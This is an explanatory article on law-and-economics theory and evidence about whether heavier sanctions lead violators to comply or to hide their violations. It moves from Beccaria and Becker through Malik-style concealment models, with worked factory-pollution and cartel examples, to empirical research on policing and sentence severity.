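# Whether sanctions for detected violations produce compliance or concealment

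## Sanctions, detection and the possible responses

Most laws and regulations carry a sanction, such as a fine, a prison term or the loss of a licence, but authorities can impose it only for the violations they discover. Anyone subject to a rule can therefore avoid the sanction by obeying the rule or by hiding the violation. A heavier penalty gives a reason for both, so anyone setting a penalty needs to know which it will mostly produce. Philosophers and economists have written since the eighteenth century about deterrence, the reduction in violations that the threat of a sanction causes. They have written much less about concealment, the effort violators spend on lowering the chance of detection.

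### A factory and its inspectors

A rule might forbid a riverside factory to discharge liquid waste untreated, with inspectors visiting from time to time. An untreated discharge is a violation even if nobody finds out. The detection probability is the chance that the authorities discover and penalise a given violation, so it depends on prosecutors and courts as well as inspectors. The expected sanction is that probability multiplied by the size of the sanction, which is roughly the average penalty per violation if the factory kept discharging for years.

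*Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998), a survey of the economic theory, uses figures that fit the factory well. Suppose one discharge does $1,000 of harm, treating the waste costs $700, and the authorities catch one discharge in four. With a fine of $4,000, the expected sanction is a quarter of that, or $1,000, so the factory does better to spend $700 on treatment. With a fine of $2,000, the expected sanction is only $500, and discharging saves the factory $200 each time.

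### What the factory can do

Treating the waste is compliance. The factory has other options, and it can combine them.

A polluter can respond to sanctions by discharging less. Its incentive to do so depends on the marginal sanction, which is how much the sanction grows as the violation becomes more serious. In one of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, each gallon of waste does $100 of harm, and the polluter's expected fine rises from $100 for one gallon to $500 for five. Under a flat fine, a factory that had already decided to dump one gallon would lose nothing by dumping the other four. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1789), in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, had told legislators to set punishments so that the offender has a motive to refrain from each part of the mischief. Polinsky and Shavell point out a drawback, which is that a schedule that rises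 steeply enough may have to start so low that it deters nobody from the smallest violations.

The factory can also cut production or close the line that makes the waste. Its incentive to do so depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the factory pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was, so it raises its price to cover that cost and sells less. Under a fault-based rule, it owes nothing once it treats the waste to the required standard, so any damage the treated water may still do gives it no reason to produce less.

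Some violators pay the fine rather than comply. If treatment cost this factory $1,500, it would do better to discharge and pay the $4,000 fine whenever inspectors caught it. Many economists would not call that a failure of the law, because when the expected fine equals the harm, it works like a price, and a factory discharges only if it gains more than others lose. A legislature that wants no discharges needs an expected sanction above the largest gain any factory could make.

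Those subject to a rule can also change their conduct so that the rule no longer covers it. If the rule names one solvent, for example, the factory may switch to another. This serves the rule's purpose if the new solvent is harmless, but defeats it if the new solvent poisons the river just as badly, even though the factory has obeyed the rule. Buell (2011), in *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, observes that sanctions both motivate and guide such changes, and that only some of them count as deterrence.

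Last, the factory can keep discharging and hide it, through a buried pipe, a night shift or a doctored logbook. Heyes (1994) refers to extensive anecdotal evidence that firms in the United States and elsewhere have made their activities harder for environmental inspectors to check. *Detection Avoidance*, by the legal scholar Sanchirico (2006), lists more methods from other fields: shredding documents, bribing witnesses, setting up offshore entities, and not taking notes in the first place.

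Reshaping and concealment both leave the inspector with nothing to report. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether an inspector who saw everything would find a violation. He would at the factory with the buried pipe, but not at the one that changed its solvent. The legality of the evasive step does not settle the matter, because a driver who speeds with a radar detector is still speeding even if the detector is legal. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, gave radar detectors and lobbying for lax environmental enforcement as examples of avoidance, and Sanchirico notes that neither is punishable in itself.

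Reshaping and concealment also call for different remedies. Lawmakers can respond to reshaping by redrafting the rule, although Buell warns that narrow rules may always lag behind the conduct, while broad standards catch people who do not deserve punishment. He would have courts ask whether the actor was deliberately evading the law. These remedies do not help with the buried pipe, because the existing rule already forbids it and the remaining problem is finding it.

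### From Beccaria to Becker

The idea that a punishment's certainty matters as well as its severity goes back to the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria's *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764). Beccaria held that a small but certain punishment makes a stronger impression than a severe one that people hope to escape. He thought that a punishment need only outweigh the expected gain from the crime, after allowing for how certain the punishment is, and that any greater severity was tyrannical.

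Bentham turned the relation into a rule that the less certain a punishment is, the larger it must be. For a fixed detection probability, this leads to the formula economists still use, which sets the fine at the harm divided by the detection probability. In the factory's case, that is $1,000 divided by 0.25, or $4,000. Beccaria thought certainty was the better tool, whereas Bentham's rule lets a larger punishment make up for a lack of certainty. This difference in emphasis continues in later research.

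Neither of them asked how much detection a state ought to pay for. The economist Gary Becker took up that question almost two centuries later. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, set out to find the combination of policing and punishment that minimises the total loss to society, counting the harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. In this framework Becker treats an offender as someone who compares the expected benefit of an offence with what he could get by spending his time and money elsewhere. The expected utility of the offence is

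EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, f the punishment in money terms, Y the income from the offence, and U the offender's utility, meaning how much he values a given sum. For a risk-neutral offender, who regards a one-in-four chance of losing $4,000 as exactly as bad as a certain loss of $1,000, utility can simply stand for money. The expression then reduces to Y − pf, and only the product of probability and punishment matters.

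The argument for rare and heavy fines follows from that product. Detection costs money. American governments spent over $4 billion on police, criminal courts and corrections in 1965, according to figures that Becker took from a presidential commission, and wages and salaries made up 85 to 90 per cent of police costs. A fine costs society almost nothing, because the money moves from the offender to the public. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a $4,000 fine with a 25 per cent probability of detection gives an expected fine of $1,000. If the fine rises to $10,000 and the probability falls to 10 per cent, the expected fine is unchanged, so a risk-neutral factory behaves as before and the state can dismiss many inspectors. The same reasoning supports a $100,000 fine with a 1 per cent probability. Becker concluded that, for risk-neutral offenders, the state would lose least by bringing the probability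 arbitrarily close to zero and raising the punishment to match.

He thought this might explain the harsh penal codes of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England, where few offenders were caught, because cutting policing visibly saved money and harsher sentences seemed to make up for it. But he did not think Bentham's rule held in general. It is correct if the probability of detection is fixed, but a state that can choose both the probability of detection and the punishment will often want to raise both for more damaging offences, catching murderers more reliably than petty thieves as well as punishing them more harshly.

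### What the argument assumes

Sanchirico judges that Becker's prescription survives more as a theoretical baseline than as practical advice. Much of the later literature relaxes its assumptions.

One assumption is that offenders are risk neutral, which Becker himself doubted. People with judicial experience commonly report that offenders respond more to a change in the probability of conviction than to a change in the punishment. In Becker's model, this means that offenders like risk, at least over the relevant range, so a rarer and heavier sanction with the same expected value deters them less. A heavy fine deters people who dislike risk well enough, but those who still commit the act bear the risk of a large loss. Polinsky and Shavell count that burden as a social cost, which generally makes the best fine smaller than the largest possible one.

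The violator must also be able to pay. If the factory's owner has assets of $50,000, a fine above that sum adds no deterrence, so an expected sanction of $1,000 requires a detection probability of at least 2 per cent.

Courts may mistakenly fine a factory that treated its waste, and the larger the fine, the more an innocent factory stands to lose. Such mistakes also weaken deterrence, because they narrow the gap between what a violator and a complier can expect to pay. Becker added that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high, so raising the punishment can lower the probability of conviction even if the offender does nothing to avoid it.

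The most important assumption here is that the violator cannot change the detection probability. The state sets it, and the factory takes it as given. Sanchirico complains that enforcement theory has depicted detection this way almost without exception, with the violator playing no active part. Malik dropped the assumption and let offenders spend resources on avoiding capture. The highest possible fine is then not necessarily the best one, because a larger fine makes it worth spending more to escape it. The formal version of how a violator weighs hiding against complying builds on this step. Beccaria made a similar point much earlier when he wrote that very severe punishments lead men to commit further crimes to avoid the penalty for the first.

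In the model of *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*, the maximal fine remains optimal when inspectors arrive unannounced, but a lower fine may be better when they give notice.

### What a count of detected violations can mean

It is hard to check which response a sanction produces because violations are usually hidden. An environmental agency can count the illegal discharges it has caught. That count equals the number of violations multiplied by the detection rate, and the agency has to guess at both. Becker's model contains the same identity, with convicted offences equal to all offences multiplied by the probability of conviction.

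In one hypothetical river district, factories make 100 illegal discharges in a year and the agency detects 20 per cent of them. In another, factories make 40 and the agency detects 50 per cent. Both districts report 20 detected violations, although the first has two and a half times as many illegal discharges.

Changes over time are no easier to read. Suppose the first district raises its fines and the count drops from 20 to 10. At least two histories fit the figures:

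| | Violations | Detection rate | Detected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the higher fine | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| After, if half the violations stop | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| After, if violators hide twice as well | 100 | 10% | 10 |

The higher fine has halved the pollution in the second row, but in the third it has led polluters to bury their pipes. A rising count of reported cases also does not show that violations are increasing. If the district hired more inspectors, violations might fall from 100 to 60 while the detection rate rose to 50 per cent, and the agency would report 30 cases instead of 20.

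An agency cannot work out its detection rate just from how often its inspectors visit, because the rate also depends on what the factory did before they arrived, which the agency cannot see. Bentham faced a similar problem with counterfeiters. He wanted the punishment to outweigh the profit from the earlier offences that a caught offender had probably committed undetected, and he admitted that this calculation was "random" but that legislators could not avoid it.

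Becker's comparison of conviction rates for seven serious felonies had the same weakness, because he divided convictions by an estimated number of offences. He warned that the ratios "unquestionably contain a large error". Untreated discharges into a river may be even harder to count than burglaries, since a burglary has a victim who may call the police and a discharge may have no witness outside the factory.

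Becker also used a by-product of concealment, the holding of cash, as evidence that crime had grown. Currency in circulation had risen from 5 per cent of American consumer spending in 1929 to 8 per cent in 1965, despite the spread of credit cards. He suggested that illegal business explained the rise, because cash leaves no record. The inference is ingenious but loose, since people hold cash for many reasons.

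The ambiguity also makes enforcers hard to supervise. A ministry, for example, may be unable to tell whether a district is law-abiding or its inspectors are lazy. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a theoretical paper on misbehaviour that outsiders cannot observe, such as doping in sport, considers a principal who relies on someone else to monitor. When several levels of monitoring lead to the same observable outcome, the principal can get the monitor to provide only the lowest of them.

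The effect of higher penalties is especially hard to evaluate from enforcement records. A heavier fine may reduce violations, but it may also reduce the detection rate by making concealment more worthwhile, and either effect lowers the number of recorded violations. To separate the two, researchers need a measure of violations or concealment that does not depend on what enforcers detect.

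## How a violator weighs complying against hiding

A heavier fine can have two effects: fewer violations and better hiding. A simple model can separate them because it specifies what the violator gets from complying and from hiding. *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates* (Friehe and Miceli, 2016) uses a compact version of Malik's model. This version becomes even simpler if the authority's inspection effort stays fixed.

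### Whether to violate and how much to hide

A person can gain b dollars by breaking a rule. If he breaks it, he can also spend e dollars on concealment. The detection probability, p(e), falls as he spends more, though each further dollar achieves less than the one before. If the authorities detect the violation, he pays a fine f. He is risk neutral, so on average violating costs him

e + p(e)·f

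He chooses the level of concealment that makes this sum as small as possible. Call that smallest sum C(f), the cost of violating:

C(f) = minimum over e of [e + p(e)·f]

He violates if b is larger than C(f) and complies if it is smaller. Anything that raises C(f) therefore increases deterrence.

Another dollar of concealment is worth spending as long as it takes more than a dollar off the expected fine. He stops when the saving has fallen to exactly one dollar:

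−p′(e)·f = 1

Let p′(e) be the change in the detection probability from one more dollar of concealment spending, e. If the fine, f, doubles, the last dollar the violator spent on concealment, which used to save him one dollar in expected fines, now saves two, so he spends more. Concealment grows with the fine at the rate −p′(e)/(p″(e)·f). This rate is positive because concealment lowers detection (p′ is negative) with diminishing returns (p″ is positive). Sanchirico calls this link between the penalty and concealment the "detection avoidance principle".

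In this model, a heavier fine never increases violations, because a violator cannot hide well enough to make violating cheaper than it was under the lighter fine. Anything he does under a $200 fine he could also have done under a $100 fine, spending the same amount on concealment and losing less if inspectors caught him. So if violating is worthwhile for him at $200, it was already worthwhile at $100.

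How far it reduces them depends on the detection probability that remains after he has hidden. For a small increase in the fine,

dC/df = p(e)

This follows from the envelope theorem. The violator has already chosen the amount of concealment that minimizes his total cost, so adjusting it slightly saves him nothing, and he faces the extra fine with probability p(e). As the fine rises, he hides more and p(e) falls. An extra dollar on the fine adds 50 cents to the expected cost of violating when the detection probability is 50 per cent, but only 5 cents when it is 5 per cent.

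### A worked example

Suppose a violator who spends e dollars on concealment faces a detection probability of p(e) = 0.5·exp(−0.1e). The authorities then detect half of unconcealed violations. Spending $10 cuts the probability to about 18 per cent, and spending $20 cuts it to about 7 per cent. Suppose also that people's gains from violating are spread evenly between $0 and $100.

With this formula, the best level of concealment is e = 10·ln(f/20) for any fine above $20. At $20 or less, hiding costs more than it saves.

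| Fine | Spent on concealment | Detection probability | Cost of violating | People who violate | Detected violators per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0 | 50% | $10.0 | 90.0% | 45.0 |
| $100 | $16.1 | 10% | $26.1 | 73.9% | 7.4 |
| $200 | $23.0 | 5% | $33.0 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| $1,000 | $39.1 | 1% | $49.1 | 50.9% | 0.5 |

When the fine doubles from $100 to $200, violations fall by 9 per cent and detected cases fall by 55 per cent. An agency that used its case count to measure violations would overstate the fall in violations about sixfold.

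If nobody could hide, doubling the fine from $100 to $200 would end violations. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, a $100 fine has an expected value of $50, so half the population would violate. A $200 fine has an expected value of $100, which is the most anyone can gain by violating, so nobody would. When people can hide, it takes a fine of about $1,090 to bring violations down to half the population and about $162,000 to end them, which few violators could pay.

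The expected fine is $10 per violator in every row of the table, whether from a one-in-two chance of paying $20, a one-in-ten chance of paying $100, or a one-in-twenty chance of paying $200. Fines above $20 deter more people only because violators have to spend money on hiding. Someone who would gain $30 from a violation complies under the $200 fine because hiding well enough has become too expensive for him. Doubling the fine from $100 to $200 also reduces revenue slightly, from $739 to $670 per 100 people, because fewer people violate and each violator still pays $10 on average.

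The expected fine stays at $10 because the formula assumes that each dollar spent on concealment cuts the detection probability by the same proportion. With other formulas, it may rise or fall. The example also assumes that everyone is equally good at hiding violations, which is not true of people or firms. But the direction of the results depends only on concealment having diminishing returns and the violator being able to compare expected costs.

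### Doubling detection instead

The state could leave the fine at $100 and double its base detection rate, the share of unconcealed violations that it discovers, from 50 to 100 per cent in the example. Violators respond as they did to the doubled fine. They spend $23.0 on concealment, the cost of violating rises to $33.0, and 67.0 per cent of people violate.

The records look different, however. Inspectors still catch 10 per cent of violators, the same rate as before the reform, because the extra hiding has cancelled out the extra inspection. Detected cases therefore fall by 9 per cent, as violations do, from 7.4 to 6.7 per 100 people. Under the doubled fine, they had fallen to 3.3. A ministry comparing the two policies might credit the fine with a far larger effect, although both prevented the same number of violations. It might also conclude that the new inspectors had achieved nothing,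 since the share of violators they catch has not changed.

The violator's choice in this example depends only on the base detection rate multiplied by the fine. Becker's claim that certainty and severity can substitute for each other therefore still holds, although both now deter much less. On these assumptions, raising the fine still looks better than raising the detection rate because it costs less.

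Under other assumptions, adding inspectors and raising fines affect concealment differently. If the new inspectors take samples downstream, they make a buried pipe less useful for concealment, which a higher fine does not do. If they only visit the factory gate more often, the owner of a well-buried pipe may be indifferent to the extra visits. Raskolnikov and Dari Mattiacci (2021) argue more broadly that in a large set of cases the trade-off between certainty and severity is much less clear-cut than scholars generally suppose.

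### When violators choose how much to violate

In the simple model, violators face a yes-or-no choice, but many violators also decide how often or how badly to break the rule. When they do, a heavier fine can make things worse, which the simple model rules out.

In *Deterrence and avoidance*, Nussim and Tabbach (2009) consider an offender who can reduce his expected punishment either by moving from criminal to legal activities or by putting more into avoidance. They show that increasing punishment or enforcement effort may increase crime.

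A factory with ten loads of waste illustrates how this can happen. The most expensive load costs $95 to treat, the next $85, and so on down to $5. Each load the factory dumps has a 50 per cent chance of being detected, and each detected load brings a separate fine. The factory can bury a pipe for $350, which cuts the chance of detection to 5 per cent for every load.

| Fine per load | Does the factory buy the pipe? | Loads dumped | Loads detected on average | Factory's net gain |
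|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | No | 5 | 2.5 | $125 |
| $200 | Yes | 9 | 0.45 | $55 |
| $400 | No | 0 | 0 | $0 |

With a $100 fine, each openly dumped load costs the factory $50 in expected fines, so it dumps the five loads that would cost more than $50 to treat. With a pipe it would dump nine, but its gain after paying for the pipe would be only $100, less than the $125 it makes without one. With a $200 fine, open dumping costs $100 a load in expected fines and is no longer profitable, but the pipe is. Each load dumped through it costs only $10 in expected fines, so the factory dumps nearly everything. Doubling both detection probabilities instead of the fine would have the same effect.

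The envelope argument still holds, since the heavier fine leaves the factory worse off, with $55 instead of $125. But the fine no longer makes the factory dump less, because one purchase protects every load. At $400, dumping is unprofitable even with the pipe, and the factory treats all its waste. In this example a moderate increase in the fine does harm and a very large one works, so a legislature that stopped at $200 would have picked the worst of the three fines.

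Nussim and Tabbach show that raising the opportunity cost of crime reduces both crime and avoidance. The state can do this by making the legal alternative more attractive, for example through subsidies or vocational training. Suppose the state pays the factory $30 for each load it treats. Dumping now saves the factory $30 less per load, so under the $200 fine it would recover only $180 of the pipe's $350 price. It therefore does not buy the pipe and treats all ten loads. The subsidy costs the state $300, and voters may dislike paying polluters to obey the law.

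### Raising the whole fine or raising it at the margin

A legislature can increase fines by adding the same amount to all of them or by making them rise faster as the violation gets worse. Only the second method raises the marginal sanction, and this difference matters more when violators can hide their violations.

In the worked example, a violator facing a $100 fine hides until the detection probability is 10 per cent. Suppose his fine rises by $10 for every further gallon he discharges, so that an extra gallon adds about $1 to his expected fine. If the legislature adds a flat $100 to every fine, he hides more and the probability drops to 5 per cent. An extra gallon then adds only about 50 cents, so if he still violates, he has less reason to limit his discharge than before. If the legislature instead keeps his present fine at $100 but charges $30 for each further gallon, he has no new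 reason to hide the gallons he already discharges, and the next one adds about $3. Doubling the whole schedule leaves the expected fine for an extra gallon at $1, because the charge per gallon doubles while the detection probability halves.

In *Crime and punishment: When tougher antitrust enforcement leads to higher overcharge*, Jensen, Kvaløy, Olsen and colleagues (2013) work out this distinction for cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree on prices. The severity of the violation is the overcharge, the amount by which the cartel's price exceeds the competitive one. The firms choose both the overcharge and how much to spend on hiding. Jensen and colleagues cite cartel members who used unregistered mobile phones and encrypted messages, kept secretaries out of the arrangements and met abroad.

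Their model follows the cartel over many periods, and in each one any member can betray the others. If there is a leniency programme, which spares or reduces the fine of a member that reports the cartel, a firm may prefer to report. Suppose the authorities now raise all fines by the same amount. Staying in the cartel becomes less attractive, but reporting pays as well as it did before, because a firm that reports pays only the reduced fine. To keep its members from reporting, the cartel has to make detection less likely, so it spends more on hiding. The lower probability then changes what a higher price is worth. In each period, a slightly larger overcharge brings in roughly

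(1 − p)·g − p·F′

where g is the extra profit if nobody detects the cartel and F′ is the marginal fine. With g at $10 million and F′ at $20 million, the extra overcharge is worth $4 million when the detection probability is 20 per cent, and $7 million when it is 10 per cent. The cartel therefore raises its price. If the authorities increase the marginal fine and leave the general level alone, it lowers its price.

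The result holds only with a leniency programme. Without one, the cartel risks a member quietly undercutting the agreed price and taking the others' customers. The higher the agreed price, the more a firm can make by doing this. A heavier fine makes membership less valuable, so the cartel has to lower its price to reduce the temptation. Jensen and colleagues find that in this case a heavier fine always leads to a lower overcharge. A leniency programme changes this because members can threaten to report one another if anyone undercuts. The threat is credible because once one firm reports, the others do better to report too.

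The result also requires a leniency programme so generous that a firm does better by joining a cartel and then reporting it than by never joining, which is a demanding condition for a real programme. The clearest version of the result also assumes that a detected firm must surrender its illegal profit for the period. If the firm can keep the profit, a higher price makes reporting more tempting, which gives the cartel more reason to hold the price down. A heavier fine can still raise the overcharge when firms keep the profit, but in the limiting cases that Jensen and colleagues examine, this happens only if the probability of detection is small.

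They were nonetheless worried about how authorities had been raising cartel fines. American sentencing guidelines set the base fine at 20 per cent of the commerce affected, so courts don't have to work out the actual gain or loss. The European Union capped fines at 10 per cent of a firm's annual turnover. They thought the previous decade's increases had mostly raised fines in general and done little to single out the cartels with the largest overcharges.

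### When enforcers respond as well

An authority may change its enforcement effort when it sees violators hiding more. Friehe and Miceli analyse this by letting violators choose how much to conceal at the same time as the authority chooses its effort. The authority wants to minimise the harm from violations plus its own spending.

A heavier fine gives the authority a reason to work harder, because each additional detection now carries a bigger penalty and so deters more. It also makes violators hide more. If hiding makes the authority's work less productive, it may decide that some of its inspectors are no longer worth their pay. In the notation of the simple model, with m for enforcement effort, an extra dollar on the fine changes the cost of violating by

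p + f·(∂p/∂m)·(dm/df)

The first term is the effect from the simple model, which is always positive. The second is the authority's response. The violator's own response does not appear because the envelope theorem again removes it. In this model, hiding can increase crime only if the authority also cuts its effort by enough to outweigh the direct effect of the fine.

Friehe and Miceli show algebraically that a heavier fine can increase crime, but they give no numerical case. The condition is demanding, because hiding has to undermine inspection more than it does in the worked example. In that example, the detection probability is the product of one term for inspection and another for hiding. Their equations imply that a heavier fine always reduces crime when the probability has this form. With the example's particular formula, the authority does not change its effort when the fine rises.

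Friehe and Miceli wanted to explain why the United States has a much higher incarceration rate than other developed countries without a correspondingly lower crime rate. In their model, a society might accept more crime in return for savings on enforcement, or because its citizens regard the heavier sanction as fair. Voters who are unlikely to become victims and pay much of the tax might also prefer that combination. Friehe and Miceli do not test the model against data, and the American figures have many other possible explanations.

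A low penalty can also weaken enforcement. *Catch Laffer If You Can* (Distefano and Reito, 2025) presents a model of tax evasion in which taxpayers always try to evade when tax rates are low, because the agency has so little to recover that it puts little effort into auditing. A tax is not a sanction, but an environmental agency that can recover only trivial fines may similarly lose interest in enforcement.

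### How large the fine should be

Becker argued for very large fines on the basis that they cost society almost nothing. According to *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*, Malik objected that this stops being true once violators can hide, because they spend extra money on pipes, lawyers and shredding that benefit nobody else. Sanchirico calls this spending deadweight loss, and gives the example of companies that spend money designing and policing document "retention" policies instead of on production. He adds that innocent people may also spend more on protecting themselves against a mistaken accusation, though on a smaller scale. Tabbach and Nussim (2008), in *Controlling Avoidance*, also describe efforts to avoid punishment as socially wasteful.

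To see how much this matters in the worked example, suppose each violation does $60 of harm, violators own no more than $200, and the base detection rate stays at 50 per cent. The following figures are for 100 people and leave out the cost of inspectors.

| Fine | Violators' gains | Harm to others | Spent on concealment | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $6,000 | $0 | −$1,000 |
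| $20 | $4,950 | $5,400 | $0 | −$450 |
| $100 | $4,660 | $4,430 | $1,190 | −$960 |
| $200 | $4,450 | $4,020 | $1,540 | −$1,110 |

A $20 fine gives the best result because it is the largest that no violator bothers to hide from. The $200 fine prevents a third of the violations, but by this accounting society would be better off with no fine.

The $20 fine still comes out best if the polluter's profit is left out, as many readers will think it should be. The total cost of harm and concealment is then $5,400 under the $20 fine and $5,560 under the $200 fine. The ranking changes only if the money spent on hiding is left out too. Friehe and Miceli show that a state which cares only about harm and its own enforcement costs should always set the highest possible fine. Malik's argument therefore depends on counting the money violators spend on hiding as a loss to society. Friehe and Miceli report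 that most of the literature takes this wider view and includes criminals' payoffs.

A better defense of Becker is that the table keeps inspection fixed, whereas he would have cut it as the fine rose. If the state sets the fine at $200 and lets the base detection rate fall to 5 per cent, violators behave as they did under the $20 fine. Nobody hides, 90 per cent of people violate, and the state saves most of the cost of its inspectors. In this example the largest possible fine is best after all, provided that detection falls as the fine rises.

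Langlais (2008), in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, examines a setting where more detection effort also makes avoidance more worthwhile. Raising the fine while reducing monitoring then has opposing effects on concealment, because the larger fine gives violators more to lose but less monitoring reduces what they gain from hiding. Langlais finds that if avoidance responds more to how often sanctions are imposed than to how severe they are, the fine should always be as high as possible.

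Malik's conclusion is stronger when the benefit of hiding doesn't depend on the number of inspectors. For example, a factory might bribe a foreman who would otherwise go to the newspapers. His silence is worth no less to the factory when the state dismisses half its inspectors, and twice as much when the fine doubles. Replacing inspectors with larger fines would then lead to more bribes.

Langlais notes that more repressive policies lead to fewer arrests while the number of crimes may go up. This can happen even where the highest fine is the best one. In the worked example, doubling the fine from $100 to $200 and halving the base detection rate to 25 per cent leaves violations at 73.9 per cent and halves the number of detected cases. If the state instead cuts the rate to 20 per cent, violations rise to 76.1 per cent despite the doubled fine.

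A polluter who moves his profits abroad also poses a different problem for the legislature from one who hides the discharge itself. *Too much or not enough crimes?*, a theoretical paper on penal enforcement, considers criminals who protect their illegal gains in case they are arrested, and concludes that in that case it is never optimal to set the fine below its maximum.

Prison differs from the fines discussed so far because nobody receives the time a prisoner loses, and taxpayers pay to hold him. Tabbach (2010), in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, argues that avoidance can then benefit society. What an offender spends on hiding helps deter him, and it can replace punishment that would cost society more.

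Suppose the sanction in the worked example is a prison term that the offender would pay $100 to avoid, and that holding him costs taxpayers another $100. He spends $16.1 on hiding and has a 10 per cent chance of imprisonment, so violating costs him $26.1 and taxpayers $10 on average, for a total of $36.1 per violator. If nobody could hide, deterring the same people would take an expected prison burden of $26.1, and taxpayers would spend another $26.1 imposing it, for a total of $52.2. With a fine, hiding raises the total cost instead of lowering it, because the state could deter the same people with an expected fine of $26.1 at no cost to society, and the $16.1 that violators spend on hiding would be wasted.

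Tabbach concludes that Malik's case against maximal sanctions holds only when fines are the sole punishment. He argues that if imprisonment is the sole punishment, it should be as long as possible. He thinks the penalties for obstruction and perjury should discourage avoidance as little as possible, or even encourage it, though he does not infer that these acts should go unpunished.

Friehe and Miceli are less definite about prison. In their model the authority pays for the prison terms it imposes, so a longer sentence may raise or lower its total costs. A sentence below the maximum can therefore be best, even for an authority that gives no weight to what offenders gain or lose.

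## What deterrence research says about detection and severity

In the worked example, doubling the fine and doubling the base detection rate prevented the same number of violations. Real offenders do not seem to treat the two as equal. In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reviewed the economic research, mainly from the previous twenty years. They found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to attractive lawful work, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions. They described the overall evidence for deterrence as mixed.

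In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin concludes from several reviews of the research that the chance of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment.

Apprehension is only the first part of the detection probability. Prosecutors must then bring a case, a court must convict, and a judge must impose a sanction. If police catch 20 per cent of burglars and the courts punish half of those, the detection probability is 10 per cent, and in Becker's model it makes no difference which of the two rates the state improves. Nagin points out that nearly all the evidence concerns apprehension. A law that obliges judges to imprison every convicted burglar also makes punishment more certain, but a legislature can't learn from studies of policing whether such a law would deter anyone.

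### Police numbers

Researchers usually report these effects as elasticities, meaning the percentage change in crime that goes with a 1 per cent change in the probability or severity of punishment. Entorf (2012), in *Certainty and Severity of Sanctions in Classical and Behavioral Models of Deterrence*, cites a 1994 survey of 20 studies that compared crime rates across places. The median elasticity was about −0.7 for probability and −0.4 for severity. Taken at face value, a 10 per cent higher probability of punishment goes with about 7 per cent less crime, and a 10 per cent heavier punishment with about 4 per cent less.

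Those figures are hard to trust. Enforcement may affect crime, but crime also affects enforcement, since a city with a crime wave may hire more officers, or its overloaded courts may convict a smaller share of offenders. Many studies also measure the certainty of punishment by dividing convictions or solved cases by reported crimes. If victims start reporting more burglaries, the recorded crime rate rises and this measure of certainty falls, even if the actual number of burglaries hasn't changed.

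Entorf also describes a meta-analysis of 700 studies whose results varied widely by type of offence. Deterrence was clearest for speeding, tax evasion, serious theft and fraud, and hardly appeared for manslaughter and drug dealing. Tax evasion and fraud are among the easier offences to hide, so concealment may account for part of the apparent effect on them.

Chalfin and McCrary (2013), in *The Effect of Police on Crime*, used data on 242 large American cities from 1960 to 2010. They argued that the main obstacle to a good estimate was errors in the standard counts of police officers, which made the effect of police look smaller than it was. They corrected for these errors by combining two independent counts for each city, and concluded that older studies of the same kind had probably understated the effect by a factor of five. When crimes were weighted by their cost to victims, the corrected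 elasticity was about −0.5, so a city that hired 10 per cent more officers could expect the cost of crime to fall by about 5 per cent. They also confirmed a surprising earlier finding that police reduce violent crime more than property crime.

This estimate combines deterrence with incapacitation, which is the crime prevented because offenders are in jail. Reporting may also affect the estimate, since people may report more crimes when there are more officers to report them to.

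Nagin gives most weight to cases where police presence changed for reasons unrelated to crime. In September 1944, the German forces occupying Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, while fraud changed less. After the attacks of September 2001, Washington moved extra police to the area around the National Mall whenever the terrorism alert level went up. Anecdotal evidence suggests that police presence increased by about 50 per cent, and recorded crime fell significantly on those days.

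In Minneapolis, 3 per cent of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. In a randomised experiment, the police department roughly doubled patrols at some of these "hot spots", and total crime calls there fell by 6 to 13 per cent compared with the hot spots that got no extra patrols. Nagin also cites a review of nine evaluations of hot-spot policing, seven of which found significant reductions in crime. None found that much crime had moved to the surrounding streets, and some found that crime fell there too.

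The Minneapolis figures count calls to the police, which do not depend on an arrest, so they would not have fallen if offenders had only become better at escaping. The measure works less well for offences without a direct victim. Another experiment found that hot-spot policing suppressed drug markets, but the street corner would be empty whether dealers gave up or moved indoors.

Nagin distinguishes two ways in which police might deter crime. They can act as apprehension agents, who catch offenders afterwards, or as sentinels, whose presence discourages people from committing a crime at that place. He thinks most of the deterrence comes from the sentinel role. There is little evidence that faster responses to calls or better investigations increase the chance of arrest, let alone that they deter crime. This limits what anyone can infer from street policing about fraud or pollution, where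 the authorities usually have to reconstruct what happened from records that the violator may have written.

### Longer sentences

Nagin considers five studies of imprisonment convincing. They differ in the threat people faced and in what the researchers counted.

| Threat | What the researchers counted | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A short jail term for not paying a court-ordered fine | Payment of fines | Substantial |
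| 25 years or more for a third serious offence in California | Arrests | About 20 per cent fewer |
| Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia | Homicides and homicide arrests | None apparent |
| Adult instead of juvenile courts from age 18 in Florida | Individual crime histories | Very small and not statistically significant |
| Adult instead of juvenile courts across the United States | Crimes that young men reported committing | No convincing effect |

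One researcher infers that the first months in prison deter much more than extra years added to an already long sentence. The economists Helland and Tabarrok found that California's third-strike law prevented some crime, but they estimated that imprisoning people for so long probably cost far more than those crimes would have.

The Californian result is also the most open to another reading, because a man who faces 25 years in prison has as strong a reason to make himself harder to arrest as he has to commit fewer crimes. The studies that found no effect are more informative on this point. If the threat of adult courts had led young Floridians to hide their crimes better, their histories should have shown fewer crimes after they turned 18, even if they committed just as many. The histories showed no clear drop, so the heavier threat seems to have produced little deterrence and little concealment,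 unless the police pursued adults harder and so offset any drop.

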